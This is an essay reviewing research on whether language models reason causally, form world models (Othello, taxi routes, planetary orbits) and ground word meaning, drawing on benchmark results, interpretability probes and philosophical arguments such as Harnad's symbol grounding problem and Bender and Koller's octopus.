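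Clarke and colleagues doubt that these CLadder scores show causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple statistical program, scored 87% using features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and the presence of words like "increase". Removing the description of the causal structure lowered five leading models' scores by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that recent models saw CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns.

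Absorbed patterns may explain part of the models' performance, but one of the paper's results doesn't fit that explanation well. In the questions about collider bias, which arises when a study selects cases based on a common effect, the right answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect". A model that had absorbed the patterns should have found these questions the easiest of all. The random forest got all of them right, but with reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 70% and GPT-5.2 only 59%. The missing causal structure is also weak evidence for this explanation, because a good student could often guess the structure from which probabilities the question supplies.

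Clarke and colleagues also used CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. Every commercial model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. They acknowledge that this suggests the leading models don't use the same patterns as the forest. It is strange that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally badly, and I would want to see human scores before drawing much from the result.

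*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new causal structure, story and table of data for each question to avoid familiar patterns. In one story, farmers irrigate when a subsidy is high enough and their subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion and permeable subsoil reduces it, but nobody has measured the subsoil. Comparing irrigated fields with unirrigated ones would mix up the two effects, so the right response to some questions is that they can't be answered from the data.

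All 12 models recovered the causal structure from the story almost perfectly, which mostly takes careful reading. They differed in how well they worked out what followed from it. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra got 90% of the questions marked simply right or wrong correct, compared with 85% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 47% for Gemma 4 26B. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. A weak statistics student makes the same mistakes, and they are hard to explain as recitation because the structures were new.

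Open-ended questions remain difficult too. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the long-term consequences of imagined changes. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1.

### The same causal questions for people and models

None of these tests compares models with people. In 2017, Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann gave 48 undergraduates problems with the same structure as the smoke alarm. In one group of problems, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one of these was, given what they knew about the others. They received no probabilities, so no single number was correct, but some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

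Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the problems to four models. The rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.63 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini Pro. People and all four models rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. They differed on explaining away, which means judging one cause of a known effect to be less likely after learning that another cause is present. People did this only weakly, and GPT-4o and Claude did it more strongly. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present.

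*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models reasoned step by step, their correlations with people rose to as much as 0.85, but most models still differed from people in two ways. The first was explaining away, measured as how far the rating for one cause fell when the other cause was present rather than absent, with the effect present both times. In the smoke alarm example, the rating falls from 82 to 12, a drop of 70 points. The drop was about 10 points for people and much larger for most models. Second, people tended to think that one cause made the other more likely even when they knew nothing about the effect, while most models treated the causes as independent.

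The small difference may be correct. Suppose each cause is present half the time, has a strength of 50%, and competes with unmentioned factors that produce the effect 40% of the time. The two ratings should then be 64 and 55, only 9 points apart. Dettki, Wu and Rehder found that people allowed more for unmentioned factors, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. Part of the difference may also come from the students' slider, which started at 50 and may have kept their ratings near the middle. Even so, earlier analyses cited in the 2025 study found that people often explain away less than they should.

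Linking the two causes looks more like a real error, although the wording of the problems doesn't fully rule out a link. The models are told that both causes "can independently bring about" the effect, which isn't quite the same as being told that the causes occur independently.

The researchers also fitted the noisy-OR formula to each model's answers to 10 of the 11 questions and used it to predict the answer to the remaining one. For several models, this worked about as well as it did for people, or better. Replacing the variables with random strings of letters made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it wasn't relying on what it had learned about cities and religion in training. By contrast, *Caliper* (2026) found that placeholder names cut five models' average accuracy on CLadder's intervention questions from 62% to 54%.

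A model can therefore rank possibilities much as people do while making few of their typical errors. Its answers may fit a causal model because the network contains one, or because it has learned to write out the right calculation. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they have looked inside simpler networks.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line and flip it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board or the rules.

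After training, the network's top prediction broke the rules only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out the possibility that the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5. It still broke the rules in only 0.02% of its predictions.

This is the network that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, in which researchers could read the board with probes and alter it. Similar probes on an untrained network got about 26% of squares wrong, far more than on the trained one, which suggests that the probes couldn't simply work out the board themselves. The network's predictions also followed the researchers' changes on some boards that no real game could produce. Remembered games couldn't explain this, because they would contain no such boards.

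At first, only fairly complicated probes could decode the board state. The follow-up study *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that simple probes worked if they labelled discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

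### Good predictions from a wrong map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually read the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets. When they forced a network trained on shortest routes to take detours at about 1% of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

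The main tests compared pairs of taxi routes. If two routes end at the same corner with the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible from there. If the routes end at different corners, at least one continuation should work for one route but not the other. The networks often failed both tests.

A model can predict the next move well without passing these tests. In Connect Four, a player can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make legal moves for most of the game. Similarly, many corners in Manhattan allow the same turns, so a network that treats two of them as the same corner makes no errors until the legal turns along the two routes differ.

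The same can happen with physical laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The law that best described its force predictions was not Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

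The Othello and taxi results are compatible because they measure different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a network represents the current position and uses it to choose the next move. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network treats the same position the same way however it was reached, including after unusual events. A network can pass the first test and fail the second. The training data also differed. Random Othello games include many unusual positions, while taxi drivers avoid most possible routes. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a network on random drives instead, it handled detours far better. Among their Othello networks, the one trained on random games did much better than the one trained on championship games.

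Language models are probably closer to the taxi case, because people write mostly about a small part of what could happen. A language model's causal model may therefore be good on subjects with plenty of text and patchy on others. Most people's causal models are also uneven, though the gaps may be in different places.

### When an agent must have a model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it chooses nearly as well as possible after many different changes to that environment. The proof assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that its decisions affect its score but not the other relevant variables, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

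The later theorem, in *General agents need world models*, covers agents that act over many steps. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and an agent can choose between the goals of getting at most k heads in 100 tosses and getting more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90. It should switch when k is about 70, so its choices reveal the coin's bias even if the agent never states it. The theorem applies the same method to every action in every state.

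It also limits the error. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the estimate will be off by at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. With P at 50% and δ at 10%, the limit is about 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 7 points for goals of 101. An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model.

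The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, which the agent can observe completely and where it can reach any state from any other. It also assumes near-optimal performance on *all* goals up to the given length. No language model meets these conditions in the real world, and the taxi network that failed after detours didn't meet them even on its own map. The theorem shows that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores it in a form a probe could read. Still, as agents succeed at longer and more varied tasks, it becomes harder to argue that they have no model of what their actions do.

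### Laws from parallel worlds

Researchers can separate discovery from recall by testing models on altered versions of known scientific laws. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (September 2026) does this for 118 problems from six sciences. For each one, the researchers altered a published formula, for example by adding a term to a law of how earthquake shaking weakens with distance. They built a simulator that follows the altered law and adds realistic noise. A model starts with no data, chooses which experiments to run, and has to work out the law from the results.

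The researchers had already tested 14 models' memory by asking for the published formulas without any data. All 14 could reproduce the formula for 11 of the problems, and none could reproduce it for 46 others. On average, the models recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time on the 11 remembered problems and 61% of the time on the 46 others, but they recovered the complete altered law only 12 to 13% of the time on both. Memory therefore helped the models find the published part of a law but not the new part. On a problem about how materials absorb light, every model recovered the well-known Beer–Lambert law and none found the added part.

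GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those whose published formulas no model could recall, while GPT-4o mini never recovered one. A causal parrot could not have recovered the altered laws, since no text states them. The alterations were scientifically plausible, so knowledge of similar laws probably helped GPT-6, as it would help a scientist. Without results from scientists working with the same simulators, we can't say whether 42% is low.

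The study also found a gap between prediction and understanding like the one in the simulated orbits. In a separate task with real data, one model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics included a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Across problems, how well GPT-6's formulas fitted the real data barely correlated (0.06) with how much of the altered law it recovered.

### Whether a world model is enough

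Even a correct causal model may not be enough for understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use cases from the philosophy of science to argue that human understanding can involve more than tracking objects, capturing causes and predicting consequences.

A model might predict an outcome without capturing the explanation that helps us understand it. In an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a huge network of dominoes is arranged so that a certain domino falls only if the number fed in at the start has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Someone enters 641, and the domino stays up. A complete model of the dominoes would predict this and explain that the domino before it didn't fall either, but the explanation that gives us understanding is that 641 is prime.

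A defender of world models can reply that a causal model can include whether the number is prime as a variable like any other. Such a model would imply that the domino would have fallen for 642. On this view, the person who sees only dominoes has a causal model with the wrong variables, and understanding partly means choosing the right ones. Gupta and Pruthi say that their cases rest on particular views of understanding, not on a universal definition.

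The choice of variables matters for ordinary judgements too. One reader of a dubious news site may predict its next false story from the last ten, while another knows that the owner pays writers by the click. They may both call the site unreliable, but only the second could say what would happen if the owner paid writers a salary instead.

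## Whether judgement needs contact with the world

A causal model of a dubious news site might have one variable for how the owner pays writers and another for how many stories are false. The diagram is just two labels joined by an arrow, and it could equally represent rain and umbrellas. Something else has to connect the labels to actual payments and stories. For people, that connection seems to depend on having dealt with such things, directly or through others who have, whereas a network trained only on text has received only more labels.

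### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word would lead only to more Chinese words. The learner could become very good at telling which symbols follow which without learning that one of them means "horse".

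Harnad proposed that a learner first ties some words to things she can perceive and tell apart, then learns the rest by description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. He was criticising the AI of the time, which handled symbols by explicit rules, and he hoped neural networks could supply the missing perception.

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the problem to language models. They distinguish form, the marks and sounds of language, from meaning, the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Those intentions are about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Training on text alone supplies only form, so they argue that a model can't learn meaning from it, however much text there is.

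Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A finds this meaningful only because she assumes somebody meant it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because helping her requires connecting words with real objects.

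Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that computes its replies doesn't need to store them. Bender and Koller's prediction about behaviour was therefore wrong, though their claim about meaning could still be right. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, A never catches the octopus out, and it is still tempting to say that the octopus's messages mean nothing until A reads them.

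The argument also applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs. They also accept that public code goes beyond form when it includes tests that specify what a program should return, although they think developers would have to equip a system to recognise those tests. Current assistants have learned from images, human ratings and automatic checks as well as from text. The octopus strictly corresponds only to an assistant that has been trained on text alone and has not yet had post-training.

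### What relations among words can settle

One reply to Bender and Koller is that meaning lies partly in how words relate to one another. Learning that bachelors are unmarried men tells us something about what "bachelor" means, and for words like "and" such relations may be all there is to learn. Relations among words can also mirror relations among things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with numerical codes for the colours. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for other colour names. It could also learn directions in a small grid of text characters, even after the researchers rotated the grid.

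However, the same relations can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose 12 colours are spaced evenly around a wheel, and a learner who has never seen a colour knows exactly how similar any two of their names are. She could match the names to the colours in 24 ways without getting any similarity wrong, by turning the wheel to any of 12 positions and flipping it over or not. In 22 of these, "red" would name some other colour. Real colours are less symmetrical, and text also connects red with blood and green with grass, but something still has to connect the words "blood" and "grass" with the right things.

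If someone shows the learner which colours "red" and "orange" name, and the two are neighbours on the wheel, only one of the 24 matchings remains and she can work out the other ten names. Once a few words are tied to things, relations among words can determine what most of the others refer to. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) separates relational grounding, which concerns how words or internal states relate to one another, from referential grounding, which concerns whether they connect to anything outside the model.

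### When a model's internal states refer to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model can have referential grounding without seeing or touching anything. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned about it from people who had handled it, or who had themselves learned about it from others. A model's training text was also written by people who had contact with the world, so the model is one more link in this chain. Its internal states can therefore carry information about uranium, much as smoke carries information about fire.

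On the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, a state represents something only if selection or learning has given it the function of carrying information about it. For example, some cells in the visual cortex evolved to fire at edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error. Smoke indicates fire but doesn't represent it, because smoke can't be mistaken. In next-token training, a network's errors are errors about text. In post-training, people also rate answers for truthfulness, so an answer can fail because of how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a function that involves the world, and that its states can therefore refer to things.

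The weak point is that raters reward what they believe to be true. If they all believe a myth, the model will learn it, so perhaps the model's function is to satisfy the raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that representations can often be wrong, since prey animals often react to predators that aren't there. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the model's states are supposed to track the facts or the raters' approval. The case that they track the facts is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when it depends on whether a program the model wrote runs or crashes.

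In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the question of whether models understand language. It cites John Searle, for whom understanding also requires being aware that one understands.

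### Judging colours, pitches and tastes

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests testing whether grounding matters by looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If the lack of senses affects a model's judgements, the effect should be clearest in judgements about sensation.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar the stimuli in each pair were. They described each stimulus in text, gave three human ratings as examples, and averaged ten ratings per pair from each model. They compared these averages with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli themselves.

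| Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches of 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness of 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| 16 spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Marjieh and colleagues also compared ratings from two halves of the human sample, which correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. On both, GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data.

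The three highest correlations are for stimuli that come with numbers. The models received each colour as a code giving its amounts of red, green and blue, so a program that only compared the numbers might do fairly well. Flavours and instruments have names but no such scale, and the models did much worse on them. Comparing numbers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models' ratings jumped at exactly an octave, and Western listeners also hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. Writing about music often mentions this, so a model could learn it from text alone.

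GPT-4's answers also depended on the language of the question. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 distinguished them when it named colour codes in Russian. In English, its usual name for 46 of 330 colours was "turquoise", while people usually gave that name to 15.

### Features of words that involve the body

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested many more concepts, using existing human ratings of about 4,400 English words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, didn't concern specific sensations or movements. Six concerned the senses, including touch and sensations inside the body, and five concerned movements of different body parts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each rated the words four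 times.

The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched one person's less closely than two people's ratings matched each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence of a weaker match.

| Model | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

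The overall decline from left to right supports the study's title, but GPT-4 did much better than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people write less about how they move, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision, and the strength of that relationship explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM 2, the figure was 26%. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, ratings of how visual a word's meaning is had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*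 (2025), Ciaccio and Rinaldi take the results as evidence that vision adds to what language provides. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains.

Training on images may not explain GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and it also matched people on taste and on sensations inside the body, which pictures hardly show. Marjieh and colleagues found that its advantage over the earlier models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (both 0.16). Xu and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 comparable to GPT-4, which they cite as a sign that even a newer model has trouble with sensation and movement. But DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so the result is also evidence that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

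A more basic problem is that people and models answered different questions. Xu and colleagues first asked the models how far they experienced a word through the senses, but got replies that the models had no body, so they asked how far "human beings" experience it instead. People were reporting their own experience, while the models were predicting what people would report. Someone who had lost her sense of smell could make the same kind of prediction about smells. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes research in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' match with the rest. That training gave the models no new senses, so part of the original gap probably came from missing information about how people rate words.

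### What comes to mind

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested whether models mention bodily and emotional experience without being asked to. They gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each. For "art", someone might list a painting, awe, a favourite concert and creativity. They sorted the answers into sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations, then compared how often people and models used each category for each word.

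No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models did no better. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave similar results.

When the researchers instead asked how strongly 751 nouns related to colour, emotion, morality and 11 other dimensions, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. The models evidently capture a good deal about which words go with feelings, but their answers mention feelings less when the question doesn't ask about them.

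The 0.97 benchmark is demanding because it compares one group's average with another's, but that doesn't explain why models from different companies differ from people in the same direction. Post-training might explain this, if it teaches assistants to give definitions rather than memories. Chlapanis and colleagues think training on text prediction is the more likely cause, but testing the same models before and after post-training would help to separate the two explanations.

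### What someone blind from birth can know

People blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to green. Marjieh et al. and Xu et al. both cite research showing that such people have rich knowledge of colour. We don't conclude from this knowledge that they see colours, or from their blindness that they have no beliefs about colour. Similarly, a model may have a concept of red even though it has no eyes, but its success at judging colour similarities doesn't show that it experiences colour.

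The comparison is limited because a blind person still has her other senses. She has held apples, felt the heat of a fire and talked with people about objects within reach. Through these experiences she has connected many words to things, and language lets her extend that knowledge to colours. Her case shows that language can make up for one missing sense, but not that it could make up for all of them.

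Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who watched German television didn't pick up German, and babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when they heard a person in the room, but not when they heard recordings. But children hear far less language than a model reads. Xu and colleagues estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A learner with that much text may not need all the help a child does, although it couldn't work out which way round to put the colour wheel from the amount of text alone.

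### Images, tools and action

Bender and Koller imagined a system trained on text and, separately, on photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It couldn't answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Current assistants have trained on images together with text and can answer questions like this, so they have at least some of the connection to the world that was missing for the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which learned language only from text.

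Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't think images are enough. They call a model's access to images, sound and video "fundamentally derivative" because it receives embeddings from an already trained network instead of exploring the world with a body. In their example, a model might treat the words "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript as neutral because it can't hear the speaker's tone. But a person reading the transcript can't hear it either, and a model that receives the recording has more information. Prior training is also a poor reason to call perception derivative, since evolution and experience shape our own visual system before we look at any particular thing.

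Their point about exploration is stronger. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point by imagining an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far richer data than any language model, but it would still only be continuing recordings. They argue that richer input doesn't enable a system to refer to the world unless the system also has the function of getting the world right.

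Tools and action can help meet both requirements. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later blog post that models have become more multimodal and more often work inside systems that use tools. When an agent checks a news site's corrections, it chooses where to look, and what it finds can prove it wrong. A person would do the same through a screen, so the agent's contact with web pages, files and programs is about as direct as ours. But an agent that can only operate a computer can't taste a soup to check whether it is too salty.

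Harnad would ask for more than skill with words. *Language Writ Large* (2024), his dialogue with GPT-4, distinguishes a Turing test in words alone from one that also requires a robot to deal with the world as we do, with its words grounded in what it can sense and do. An agent that operates a computer would fail the second test because it can't pick up a coconut. That failure is a good reason to doubt what it says about coconuts, but a much weaker reason to doubt its judgement of news sites.

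It is harder to tell whether moral judgements need contact with the world. Someone deciding whether a prank was cruel may remember being laughed at. A model can learn that people mind being laughed at, and in Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad words' meanings are correlated with people's at 0.93. But if Chlapanis and colleagues' results for single nouns extend to cases like this, a model may be less likely than a person to take the victim's feelings into account until asked about them.
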